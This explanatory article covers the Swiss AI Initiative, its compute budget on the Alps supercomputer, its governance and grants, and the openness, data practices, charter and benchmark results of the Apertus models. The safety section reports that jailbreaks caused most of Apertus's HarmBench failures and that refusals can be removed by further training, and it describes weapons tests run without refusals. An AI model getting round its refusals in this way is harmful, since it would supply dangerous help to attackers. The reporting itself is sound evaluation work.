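# The Launch of the Swiss AI Initiative by ETH Zurich and EPFL in December 2023

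## What was announced on 4 December 2023

The Swiss AI Initiative is a research programme that builds large artificial intelligence (AI) models on a public supercomputer and publishes the results. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, announced it on 4 December 2023 in a joint press release (the launch release). EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* states in its opening line that the initiative aims to make Switzerland a leading global hub for transparent and reliable AI. The initiative would build its models on Alps, a new supercomputer that engineers were still installing in Lugano.

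ETH Zurich is a technical university in Switzerland's largest city, and EPFL, in Lausanne, is its counterpart in the French-speaking part of the country. ETH Zurich runs the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which gives scientists far more computing power than a laboratory could house. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, the centre was founded in 1991. Russo (2024) writes on the centre's website that its first machine, Adula, started up that year with about half the computing power of a modern smartphone.

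A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The two institutes called this a "base model". A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model for text. It learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text, and can then write, translate and answer questions. ChatGPT, which runs on models of this kind, was a year old at the time of the launch. Training takes a huge amount of simple arithmetic, and the chip that does it best is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed for drawing images and which performs thousands of calculations at once. AI researchers budget in GPU hours, and a GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour.

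### The programme

The initiative's first aim was to develop new large language models (LLMs). They had to be transparent, give comprehensible results and meet legal, ethical and scientific criteria. Jan Hesthaven, then EPFL's provost, promised that everyone would be able to understand how the initiative had trained the models and on what data. ETH Zurich and EPFL also invited researchers from abroad to help build multilingual open-source models.

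The Swiss AI Initiative also planned foundation models for robotics, medicine, climate science and diagnostics. These were a large part of the plan, though most accounts of the launch give them little attention. On its early website, the initiative divided its work into ten strands, of which five were for new foundation models in specific domains and five ran across the fields.

The third item was a set of research questions: how people and AI will interact, what ethical framework is appropriate, how developers should handle security and data privacy, and how they can make models larger while using less energy. The institutes attached no deliverable to any of these questions, so it is hard to say what would count as an answer.

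The institutes also wanted to pass on software, expertise and base models to society and industry "as openly and directly as possible". They argued that small and medium-sized firms would need AI to stay competitive, and that both these firms and public services could draw on the initiative's open work. A support programme for AI start-ups was in preparation, but the launch release contains no budget or date for it either.

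Gerd Niehage, chief technology officer of Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, was the only person from outside the two institutes quoted in the announcement. He welcomed the initiative as an important building block for Switzerland's digital future, but offered no money, equipment or orders. The English versions differ on the role he hoped Switzerland would play in generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like). The role is "dominant" in EPFL's text and "significant" in save.ch's *Working together for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a translation of the ETH version.

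More than 75 professors had already signed up, and the institutes described the initiative as up and running.

### Ten million GPU hours

The initiative committed to using ten million GPU hours on Alps over the following twelve months. This was the only research commitment with both a quantity and a deadline. The institutes said a single GPU would need over 1,100 years at full load to do the same work (10,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 1,140 years).

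That comparison makes the pledge sound enormous. Against the machine itself it looks more modest. Alps has 10,752 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins a GPU to a conventional processor, and in a full year they could deliver 10,752 × 8,760, or roughly 94 million GPU hours. Ten million is a little over a tenth of that. Put another way, the whole machine gets through 258,000 GPU hours in a day, so the pledge was worth about 39 days of Alps. (No supercomputer runs every chip around the clock, so the true share would have been somewhat higher.)

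Ten million hours was still a large amount by the standards of academic research. In a later call for proposals, the Swiss AI Initiative said that large projects might typically request more than 500,000 compute hours. Ten million hours would cover about twenty projects of that size, or give each of the ten strands a million hours if divided evenly.

The initiative's own large language model, Apertus, came out in September 2025. Six months earlier, *Switzerland and AI*, an EPFL magazine article on the country's AI plans, gave the expected training compute as approximately three million GPU hours. *Apertus*, the model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), gives around six million for the main training run of the larger version, about double the earlier figure. That version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and was trained on 15 trillion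 tokens, or fragments of text.

Their other measurements support this. With 4,096 GPUs running, each processed 723 tokens per second, so 15 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 million GPU hours. At that speed, the three million hours estimated earlier would have covered fewer than eight trillion tokens, about half of the training data.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that six million GPU hours is a minimum. It excludes time spent loading the model, time lost to breakdowns, and the overhead of a slow start, when slow file storage and an Nvidia driver fault made the machine's speed fluctuate. The researchers estimate that training the model again with everything working would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That would use 8.8 million GPU hours and about five gigawatt-hours of electricity for the chips.

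| Quantity | GPU hours | Days of the whole of Alps |
|---|---|---|
| EPFL's forecast for the Swiss LLM, March 2025 | 3 million | 12 |
| Apertus 70B, main run as counted | 6 million | 23 |
| Apertus 70B, repeat run with overheads | 8.8 million | 34 |
| Pledge of December 2023 | 10 million | 39 |
| All 10,752 chips for a year | 94 million | 365 |

One model on the scale of Apertus would have used most of the ten million GPU hours and left little for medicine, robotics or the climate. The initiative did not have to choose, because the pledge became what EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* page now describes as an initial investment, with further computing commitments to follow. The large model also came too late to fit within the original twelve months. VandeVondele reported in *The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS)*, slides for a visit to the centre in January 2025, that a 70-billion-parameter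 model was then in training.

### When Alps went live

The initiative depended on Alps, a supercomputer that was not yet finished. In its version of the launch release, EPFL said Alps would go live in February 2024 with 10,000 GPUs, while ETH Zurich said in its version that this would happen in spring 2024, with more than 10,000.

Neither date matches a clear milestone, partly because "going live" can mean several things for a machine that arrives in stages. Some researchers were using it before the announcement. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025), a paper by CSCS staff on adapting Alps to machine learning, mentions an early-access phase in 2023 for the Swiss AI community. According to a talk on Alps at the supercomputing conference ISC, the first tests in late 2023 ran on only 128 nodes. Each node holds four chips, so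 the tests used 512 chips. These could have supplied about 4.5 million GPU hours in a year, too few for the initiative to keep its promise without the rest of the hardware.

CSCS was still deploying hardware and software at several sites on 9 January 2024, according to *Alps* (2024), its notice about extending the system to EPFL's campus. Nearly 11,000 superchips were in place by June, and full acceptance, the customer's formal approval of the machine, followed in July. EPFL's AI centre posted the launch text on its site under the date 6 March 2024, and the text still described Alps as due to go live in February.

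Alps officially opened on 14 September 2024, with Federal Councillor Guy Parmelin among the guests. ETH Zurich reported in *'Alps' supercomputer inaugurated* (2024) that the completed system had 10,752 superchips, and that Alps had come sixth in the June ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers before it was finished. Its speed at the time of the ranking was 270 petaflops, or 270 million billion calculations per second; the completed system reached 434. MeteoSwiss, the federal weather service, was already running its forecasts on Alps when it opened, the centre's director, Thomas Schulthess, told Euronews (2024). According to the Swiss AI Initiative's early website, the initiative's first phase was also due to end in September 2024.

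*Merlin-7*, a Paul Scherrer Institute article about the institute's own share of Alps, gives an even later date, with the machine entering test operation in 2021 and regular operation in its final form only in January 2025. On the strictest reading, Alps was almost a year late. The delay was probably shorter for the initiative, since its researchers had some chips from the start and nearly all the chips were in place by June.

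CSCS also had to adapt its systems before researchers could train on the chips. The centre had long served scientists who run simulations, and Schuppli and colleagues describe how poorly some of its practices suited AI researchers, who were unused to submitting jobs to a queue. The main file systems worked best when reading large files from start to finish, whereas training reads small pieces in random order. In a job spread over thousands of GPUs, one overheated chip can slow down all the others or stop the whole run. The centre's engineers responded with software containers that reproduce the researchers' familiar working environment, storage tailored to training, and a quick health check of the nodes just before a job starts. The launch release mentions none of this work and more or less equates access to the computer with the ability to use it.

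### How the news travelled

The Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA published a story by five o'clock that afternoon. The Swiss Times' *Swiss initiative aims to make AI more transparent* (2023) and Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative aims for global leadership in AI* are nearly identical apart from their headlines, which emphasize openness and national ambition respectively. The agency compared the planned models to ChatGPT and presented transparency as the difference. It quoted only Hesthaven. It gave February 2024 as the date for Alps, which suggests that its reporter worked from EPFL's version.

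The agency's story is a fair summary of the launch release, but it includes no independent expert's view on whether the plan was realistic. It also leaves out the ten million GPU hours, the models for medicine and robotics, the start-up programme and Swisscom. It presents the initiative as a Swiss answer to ChatGPT on a very fast computer, and readers that evening could not tell from it how much of the computer the initiative was going to get.

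Other organisations edited the announcement to suit their own purposes. Cyber Valley, a German AI research network, published the ETH version as *ETH Zurich launches joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, leaving out the passage on Switzerland's digital sovereignty and the aim of making the country a global leader. It also mistakenly changed the "AI base models" for industry to "AI-based models", which could be almost any software. Two days after the launch, the regional promotion agency GGBA published *EPFL and ETHZ unite to establish the "Swiss AI Initiative"* (2023), which kept the sovereignty argument and the spring date but replaced the ten million GPU hours with "an immense amount of computing power".

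## Who took part and who led

According to EPFL's version of the release of 4 December 2023, more than 75 professors from all over Switzerland had signed up by launch day, and the initiative aimed to pool the knowledge of around a dozen universities, universities of applied sciences and research institutes. Readers are now more likely to see a later figure of over 800 researchers, which counts something different.

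### From 75 professors to 800 researchers

On its early website, the Swiss AI Initiative reported over 70 professors and named their institutions: ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS, the University of Zurich, University Hospital Zurich, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), its western Swiss counterpart HES-SO, the Swiss Data Science Center, and two AI research institutes, Idiap in Martigny and IDSIA in Lugano. That list has ten institutions, or nine if CSCS is counted as part of ETH Zurich, which runs it. IDSIA belongs to two universities that could each be counted separately, but even then "around a dozen" is a generous rounding. The universities of Basel, Bern, Geneva and Lausanne were not on the list.

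The undated page describes a first phase ending in September 2024, so it shows the initiative at some point during that phase, not necessarily on launch day. The difference between 75 professors and 70 is too small to mean much.

In October 2024 the two schools still reported over 70 professors, now described as "AI-focused", and "over 10 academic institutions", according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*, a July 2025 preview of the initiative's language model, mentions the 800 researchers. This total includes the professors, according to EPFL's page about the initiative, and describes expertise that the initiative can draw on. That leaves about ten other researchers per professor, roughly the size of a research group with its doctoral students and postdocs, so the figure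 probably counts whole groups.

In its guidelines for a 2025 funding round, the Swiss AI Initiative offered the winning projects about 48 person-months of engineering help in total, equivalent to four engineers working full time for a year.

The number of professors has hardly changed since the launch. The Swiss AI Initiative's home page still listed 70 in 2026.

### What signing up involved

The professors who signed up kept their chairs, teaching and other research, and the launch release set no minimum number of hours. Swissinfo, in its version of the news agency's story, reported that the schools had already "recruited" them, which sounds as if they were hired. ZHAW wrote, more accurately, that they had "committed their time and know-how".

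ZHAW's *Successful launch of the "Swiss AI Initiative"* names four ZHAW scientists, Mark Cieliebak, Alisa Rupenyan-Vasileva, Thilo Stadelmann and Kurt Stockinger, who would contribute to work on health, vision and robotics, education, and multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text). Developers often train robots on video of a task filmed from a bystander's position, and Stadelmann thought it would help to add footage from the viewpoint of whoever is doing the task. The partners planned to bring in large datasets of this kind. He also argued that a broad collaboration had an advantage over a single company because it could combine many disciplines and the data they already held.

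IDSIA sent a larger team. A week after the launch, USI, one of IDSIA's two parent universities, published *The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence participates in the Swiss AI Initiative* (2023), which lists eight people: director Andrea Rizzoli, scientific director Marco Zaffalon, professor Fabio Crestani, and five researchers. One of the researchers, Fabio Rinaldi, led the institute's contribution to health models, in a working group under Gunnar Rätsch of ETH Zurich and Marcel Salathé of EPFL. IDSIA would also help develop the shared infrastructure and work on the reliability of training data and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

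A count of professors would leave out researchers like Rinaldi's colleagues, which is one reason the figures of 75 and 800 can refer to much the same community. The two notices also suggest that smaller institutions joined by placing a few specialists in groups that ETH Zurich and EPFL ran.

### Eleven themes

On its early website, the initiative announced ten research strands but listed eleven. Five were application themes, each aimed at a foundation model for one field. The other six were cross-cutting themes, which dealt with needs shared by all large models, such as security or efficient training. The extra strand may be the work on advanced LLMs, which was perhaps counted separately.

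| Theme | Kind | Scientific leads |
|---|---|---|
| Sciences | Application | Brbic, Schwaller, Marinkovic |
| Health | Application | Rätsch, Salathé, Fellay |
| Education | Application | Käser, Sachan |
| Sustainability and climate | Application | Mishra, Schemm, Hoefler, Salzmann |
| First-person vision and robotics | Application | Alahi, Pollefeys, Katzschmann |
| Fundamentals of foundation models | Cross-cutting | Yang, He, Zdeborova, Flammarion |
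| Human-AI alignment | Cross-cutting | Ash, Gulcehre |
| LLM security, red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) and privacy | Cross-cutting | Troncoso, Tramèr |
| Large-scale multimodal models | Cross-cutting | Cotterell, Zamir |
| Tools and infrastructure for scaling | Cross-cutting | Klimovic, Falsafi |
| Advanced LLMs | Cross-cutting | Bosselut, Jaggi, Schlag |

Part of this structure must have existed at or very near the launch, because USI's notice of 11 December 2023 already lists the same five application fields and names Rätsch and Salathé as heads of the health group. The launch release omits education and the general model for the sciences.

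Each theme's scientific leads shared responsibility for its progress with the participating research groups. There were 30 leads, all professors except Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich. More than half of the professors who had signed up did not lead a theme. Every theme had leads from both ETH Zurich and EPFL, and none from the other institutions.

Most of the application themes continued after the first phase under the same leaders. All four original climate leads head the climate and weather project in the Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects*, a list of work that later received computing time, although Sebastian Schemm has since moved to Cambridge. Tanja Käser and Mrinmaya Sachan, who led the education theme, jointly lead a project on teaching engineering students with language models. The robotics leads have split between two projects, one on models of the physical world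 and one that includes digital twins for surgery. Leadership changed more in health than in the other themes, and the listed projects on radiology, cancer and clinical text have leaders other than Rätsch, Salathé and Jacques Fellay.

### A committee instead of a director

The launch release names no director. It quotes Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, as well as Hesthaven of EPFL and Niehage of Swisscom. None of the three appears in the organisation described on the initiative's early website.

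A scientific steering committee set the initiative's strategic direction, decided on resources and appointed the leads of the themes. Andreas Krause and Ana Klimovic sat on it for ETH Zurich, and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut for EPFL. The two schools had equal voting power. Alexander Ilic of ETH Zurich led the coordination, with Martin Rajman of EPFL as his deputy. Joost VandeVondele of CSCS, the centre that operated the computer the initiative used, attended as an observer without a vote.

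Three of the four committee members also led themes. Klimovic led tools and infrastructure, and Jaggi and Bosselut led the language models, so the committee was partly allocating resources to its own members. This is common in academic consortia and hard to avoid where specialists are scarce. The two schools estimated in 2024 that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to develop the largest foundation models. Still, outsiders had some reason to want a more open way of allocating time on the machine.

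The committee has since added one voting member from each school, Siddhartha Mishra from ETH and Pascal Frossard from EPFL. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* lists six voting members in 2026, with VandeVondele still the observer. Ilic and Rajman now make up an executive committee.

### Two AI centres and a national institute

ETH Zurich and EPFL each have an AI centre that connects researchers from different departments. The schools announced the launch in their own names and said only that the two centres would "work closely together in future", along with the Swiss Data Science Center.

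ETH Zurich had opened its AI centre in October 2020, with Krause as chairman and 29 professors from seven departments among its core members, according to *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020), an article on the website of ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories. Its executive director was Ilic, an entrepreneur who had previously run the Swiss branch of Magic Leap, a maker of augmented-reality headsets. EPFL's centre was about three weeks old when the initiative launched. In *Opening of the new EPFL AI Center*, Rochat (2023) introduced Frossard and Salathé as its co-directors and described the centre as a body that coordinates research, teaching and events.

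This difference may explain why the early website listed the steering committee's Zurich members under the ETH AI Center but its Lausanne members simply under EPFL. By July 2025 the schools were describing the initiative as led by researchers from both centres. The EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI* now states that the centres lead it jointly.

The formal change came on 3 October 2024, when ETH Zurich and EPFL announced the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI). SNAI was taking over the language model project that the schools had announced ten months earlier. From then on it would operate the Swiss AI Initiative, with CHF 20 million from the ETH Board, the body that oversees both schools. *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute* (2024), an agency report in The Swiss Times, confirms the date but could give the impression of a second project, because it says that the institute would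 develop the first Swiss AI language model.

SNAI has two executive co-directors, Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, the executive director of the EPFL AI Center. Researchers from the two schools fill its supervisory, management and research bodies in equal numbers. The institute thus served mainly as a joint management for two existing centres, which kept their own local programmes. Ilic has coordinated the initiative since its first phase and now also helps run both SNAI, which oversees it, and one of the two centres. He is the closest the initiative has to a director, although the steering committee still decides on strategy and resources.

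In the founding release, ETH Zurich and EPFL also promised to train AI specialists for universities and industry. Swisscom, which was quoted in support of the initiative in 2023, is now a strategic partner of SNAI. Google, the private bank Julius Baer and the watchmaker Audemars Piguet have since joined as industry members.

### Applying for time on Alps

In the first phase, the steering committee appointed people to lead themes and supported them with the 10 million GPU hours pledged at the launch. Researchers can now also compete for computing time through open calls. The initiative planned to distribute between 10 and 20 million GPU hours each year in 2025 and 2026.

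The Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* describes two kinds of grant. Large projects, which need more than 500,000 GPU hours, can apply twice a year and run for one year. Small projects can apply at any time for up to 32,000 GPU hours over six months, and reviewers consider the proposals every month. The maximum of 32,000 hours would run 64 GPUs for three weeks, which is enough to adapt an existing model or test an idea but far too little to train a large model from scratch.

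Computing time does not cover doctoral students' salaries, so for the second large call, in 2025, EPFL also advertised CHF 2 million for staff and research costs, with a ceiling of CHF 1 million per project, in addition to the engineers' help. The 2025 guidelines also called for projects to use two thirds of their computing budget within the first six months. Unused hours on a supercomputer cannot be saved for later, so a project that starts slowly wastes capacity that another group could have used.

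EPFL reported in August 2026, when the fourth large call opened, that the third had distributed 8.5 million GPU hours. That is close to the whole pledge of December 2023. The fourth call closed on 14 September and invited proposals on nine topics, including health, robotics, AI safety and the use of AI in democratic processes. The main applicant must work at a public academic or research institution in Switzerland and hold at least a doctorate with two years of research experience. Partners may come from abroad.

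Professors joined the initiative in December 2023 by signing up, but because of these calls, members are now people who hold a grant. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Swiss AI Members* lists almost 120 of them, including five of the six voting members of the steering committee. Members agree to help review at most one small, two-page proposal a month.

A little over half of the members work at ETH Zurich or EPFL. About a sixth are at institutions abroad, including Stanford, MIT and the National University of Singapore. The universities of Basel, Bern, Geneva and Lausanne are now represented. ZHAW and Idiap, both among the original ten, have no one on the list, while IDSIA does. None of the twelve people IDSIA and ZHAW named at the launch holds a grant, though some may be working on projects that others lead.

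## Transparent and trustworthy: the promise and the models that followed

In EPFL's launch text, Jan Hesthaven said a model is transparent only if everyone can understand how the initiative trained it, on what data, and how it arrives at its results. He contrasted this with the language models available to the public in 2023. Apertus is the obvious model to test against these conditions.

### Degrees of openness

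Developers release models in three main ways. Customers of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, send requests to the company's computers and never receive the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, publishes the weights, or trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it, but may keep the training data and much of the code secret. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the code and either the training data or a recipe for rebuilding it. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an assessment from September 2026, gives the examples of Apertus and OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States.

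Only a fully open model can meet Hesthaven's first two conditions. Llama's weights are public, but nobody can tell from them which books or websites Meta used to train it.

Apertus 1.0 came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the weights, the training and evaluation code, scripts that rebuild the training data from public collections, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. The researchers also describe a failed attempt to speed up training. Switching to less precise numbers let the machine process about 26% more text per second, but after some 300 billion tokens the model's errors jumped and they had to switch back.

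This meets the first condition about as well as anyone could reasonably expect. Anyone can read how the team trained Apertus, but very few have the computing power to check the account by repeating the training.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues' claim that Apertus was the largest fully open language model released up to then is questionable. BLOOM, which the international BigScience collaboration released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as Apertus, and the researchers themselves name BigScience among the few groups that had published more than weights. Their narrower claim that Apertus was the first fully open model to combine 70 billion parameters with 15 trillion tokens of training text is easier to defend. By July 2026, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used the wording "one of the world's largest".

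### The training data

Most of the training text came from the web. Website owners can list the automated crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the text, so a newspaper that began to object in 2024 could still have its articles from 2015 in a training set. The Apertus team applied the objections retroactively. It fetched the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that contributed the most text. It then removed blocked content from 2013 through 2024. This reduced the English tokens by about 8% and those in other languages by 4%.

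Under this rule, a site's content can be used unless its owner objects. When the team could not retrieve a site's robots.txt file, it treated the site as usable. An author whose work appears on someone else's website cannot decide whether that work is used.

The protection of personal data was more modest. The researchers searched for email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and IBAN bank account numbers, and replaced them with neutral markers. A search for these three patterns leaves names, home addresses and medical details in place. The team did not search mathematical texts or code, because too many harmless strings in them look like personal details.

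Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tried to stop Apertus from reproducing its sources word for word. A language model normally learns from every token in a text. They used a technique called Goldfish loss, which keeps the model from learning from about 2% of the tokens, so that it never learns a passage in full. To test this, they planted excerpts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some once and others up to 128 times, and later gave the model the beginning of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, its continuations overlapped with the real text by about 0.18, no more than for excerpts that were not in the training data.

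### Why the model gives a particular answer

Hesthaven's third condition is much harder to meet. Apertus produces each token through calculations with billions of parameters, and nobody chose them by hand or knows what most of them stand for. An engineer who has the weights can repeat the calculation exactly and still not know why the model gave one answer rather than another.

Open training data makes it possible to explain some model behaviour. Of the 10,672 book excerpts in the tests, 22 were reproduced largely word for word, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. The researchers traced this to the training data, which contained other copies of the same passages with different line breaks. Goldfish loss uses the preceding 50 tokens to decide which tokens to skip, so a different line break changes which ones are skipped, and two slightly different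 copies together supply the whole passage. With a closed model, outsiders could have noticed the same recitations but not traced their cause.

That explains a pattern across many outputs. A citizen who wants to know why a chatbot built on Apertus gave one particular answer is hardly better off than with ChatGPT. On this point, the initiative promised more in 2023 than anyone knew how to do.

### What "trustworthy" meant

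The word "trustworthy" appears only in the headline of EPFL's launch text. The closest thing to a definition is the requirement that the models meet legal, ethical and scientific criteria, together with the research questions about an ethical framework, security and data privacy. The Swiss AI Initiative addressed these questions in its early themes on alignment and on security and privacy. The launch release does not discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, or catastrophic misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon.

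Both subjects were a small part of the work on Apertus. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter with eleven articles on how a model should behave, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. Article 10 requires that humans always keep ultimate control and prohibits any self-preservation or power-seeking by the AI.

To train the model on such principles, the researchers had it write ten answers to each question and scored them. Each answer used in training earned a reward equal to the share of those ten whose scores it matched or exceeded, so an answer that scored at least as well as eight of them earned 0.8. Training made highly rewarded answers more likely. An existing scoring model was good enough for factual and technical questions. For about 73,000 prompts on controversial topics, the team gave the full charter to Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's open-weight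 models, and had it rate the answers from 1 to 9. Other Qwen models and Llama had written many of the sample answers. Some of Apertus's behaviour on contested questions therefore comes from models whose training data is not public, so Apertus meets the second of Hesthaven's conditions less fully.

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Among those who gave a non-neutral reply, an average of 97% agreed with each article. But few people would object to a principle such as "Preventing Harm", and the respondents judged the principles, not answers from Apertus.

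### Safety tests and the risk of misuse

HarmBench is a standard test of how often a model complies with harmful requests, so lower scores are better. The larger Apertus scored 31.9, against 38.8 for Llama 3.3 70B, 22.5 for the largest OLMo 2 and 8.0 for the European model EuroLLM 22B. Most of Apertus's failures came from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It scored 10.3 on plain harmful requests.

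Hernández-Cano and colleagues decided not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training, and a model that refuses too much becomes less useful. The researchers left this protection to whoever builds a product on Apertus. One such product is Alpha Chat, a chatbot from the organisation Current AI. Petersen states in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that EPFL neither operates the chatbot nor manages its user data.

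When testing for the gravest dangers, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already disabled the model's refusals, so they tested it without them. When asked for household recipes for chemical, biological and similar weapons, the model produced fragments with worrying ingredients, but nothing complete or specific enough to be more useful than other easily accessible sources. It also did not recognise known dangerous procedures as potential weapons. The team concluded that nothing justified delaying the release. However, it found that the model was less resistant to false medical claims in less widely spoken languages, a notable gap because the team promotes the model for its range of languages.

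Misuse is harder to stop with open models than with closed ones. A company can block a customer who abuses its service, but ETH Zurich and EPFL cannot recall a file that someone has downloaded. *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes a dilemma for cybersecurity, in which open models such as Apertus could help defenders cope with faster and more autonomous attacks, but criminals can exploit the same capabilities.

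How much this matters depends on what Apertus adds to the tools attackers already have, which is probably little at present. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino that works extensively with Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.5 still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Attackers can download one of those models instead, as can defenders who don't need to know how the model was made.

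Apertus 1.0 passed the weapons tests because it lacked the relevant knowledge, so the result will stop being reassuring if the initiative succeeds in making each new version more capable. The team filtered its training data for opt-outs, personal details and toxic language, but none of these filters targets knowledge of weapons or hacking.

### Performance

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the instruction-trained versions of Apertus 1.0 with about twenty other models. The table gives average scores in percent. The last row covers tests that the team held back during development.

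| Area | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Tests set aside | 51.4 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 64.9 |

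Apertus trailed Llama by about 20 points in coding, mathematics and reasoning. It also scored below OLMo 2, a fully open model less than half its size, in every area except cultural knowledge, so the researchers' description of Apertus as "the leading fully open LLM" is generous. They point out that most of the other models, unlike Apertus, had gone through an extra stage of training that improves mathematics and coding.

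Apertus's strength is languages. Its training text covered 1,811 of them, and about 40% of the text was not in English. Apertus outscored Llama 3.3 in translating Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form of Switzerland's fourth national language, into German. It scored 44.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, and Llama 3.3 scored 35.6.

The data rules explain part of the gap elsewhere. The researchers took a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model and taught it to follow instructions twice, once with a standard collection of examples and once with the same collection minus those whose licences were too restrictive. The average score over 13 tests fell from 0.466 to 0.435, or nearly 7% (the researchers report 5.8%). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 0.513 to 0.253 under strict marking and from 0.538 to 0.391 under more lenient marking. A few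 scores improved. The experiment did not measure the loss from leaving out websites that had opted out.

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, also told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to do without some data, and that performance suffers. Binaghi expects only a slight loss of quality.

Version 1.5 followed in July 2026 and can process images and audio as well as text. According to EPFL, it also reasons better, follows instructions more closely and uses tools better, but the announcement gives no scores. Swissinfo reported in September that the 70-billion-parameter model still scored well below open-weight models of similar size on the team's own benchmarks, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

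Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, estimates that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one practitioner's judgement, with no published calculation to support it. But his company uses Apertus and speaks well of it, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

### A base to build on

Within weeks of the release, some users were calling Apertus "unusable". Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, replied that they had misunderstood the project. In Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model*, he describes Apertus as a general model that researchers, companies and public authorities must adapt to specific tasks, and says that the chatbots built on it caused the confusion. Two of the project's leaders agree. Imanol Schlag says that Apertus is not meant to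 compete with the most advanced commercial models, and Antoine Bosselut argues in SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* that AI becomes stronger the more specialised it is.

The critics had some reason to try Apertus as a general chatbot. On the day of the release, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* (Allen, 2025) introduced it to Swissinfo's readers in those terms, although a month later Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* rejected the claim that it was Switzerland's ChatGPT. The team had also published versions trained for conversation, with recommended instructions for running Apertus as a general chatbot.

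If Apertus is a base, it is better judged by whether anyone builds on it. By September 2026 it had more than four million downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. That count is a weak measure of use, since one person or automated system can download the same files repeatedly and many downloads are never put to use. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions.

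Some of these uses depend on the model's unusual features. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents in-house. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and cannot simply send them to a commercial service. AI Singapore adapted Apertus, among other models, for Southeast Asian languages in its SEA-LION project. Teo said full openness was a reason for the choice, since researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

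Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, was less convinced. It tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Josef Kruckenberg, who runs Liip's generative AI projects, found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. It still lagged on the criterion Liip considers most important, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not published scores with this assessment. Kruckenberg attributes some errors to the surrounding software, including one case in which the search system gave Apertus an outdated figure for Zurich's population. As of September 2026, Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

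The developers saw little of how people used the model, because others ran it on their own machines. That began to change in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo. Users can choose to send feedback that the researchers will use to improve the model, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

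## Digital sovereignty and the contrast with American and Chinese companies

The initiative promised to build its models transparently. To explain why Switzerland should build models at all, ETH Zurich and EPFL made a separate argument about who owns the computers.

According to EPFL's version of the launch release, the rapid growth of generative AI had made computing power scarce worldwide, and a handful of large multinationals owned most of it. Switzerland, however, would soon have a public machine of a kind otherwise available only to the biggest technology companies. Christian Wolfrum of ETH Zurich said science had to lead in AI and not leave the field to a few corporations. He saw this as the only way to guarantee independent research and Switzerland's digital sovereignty.

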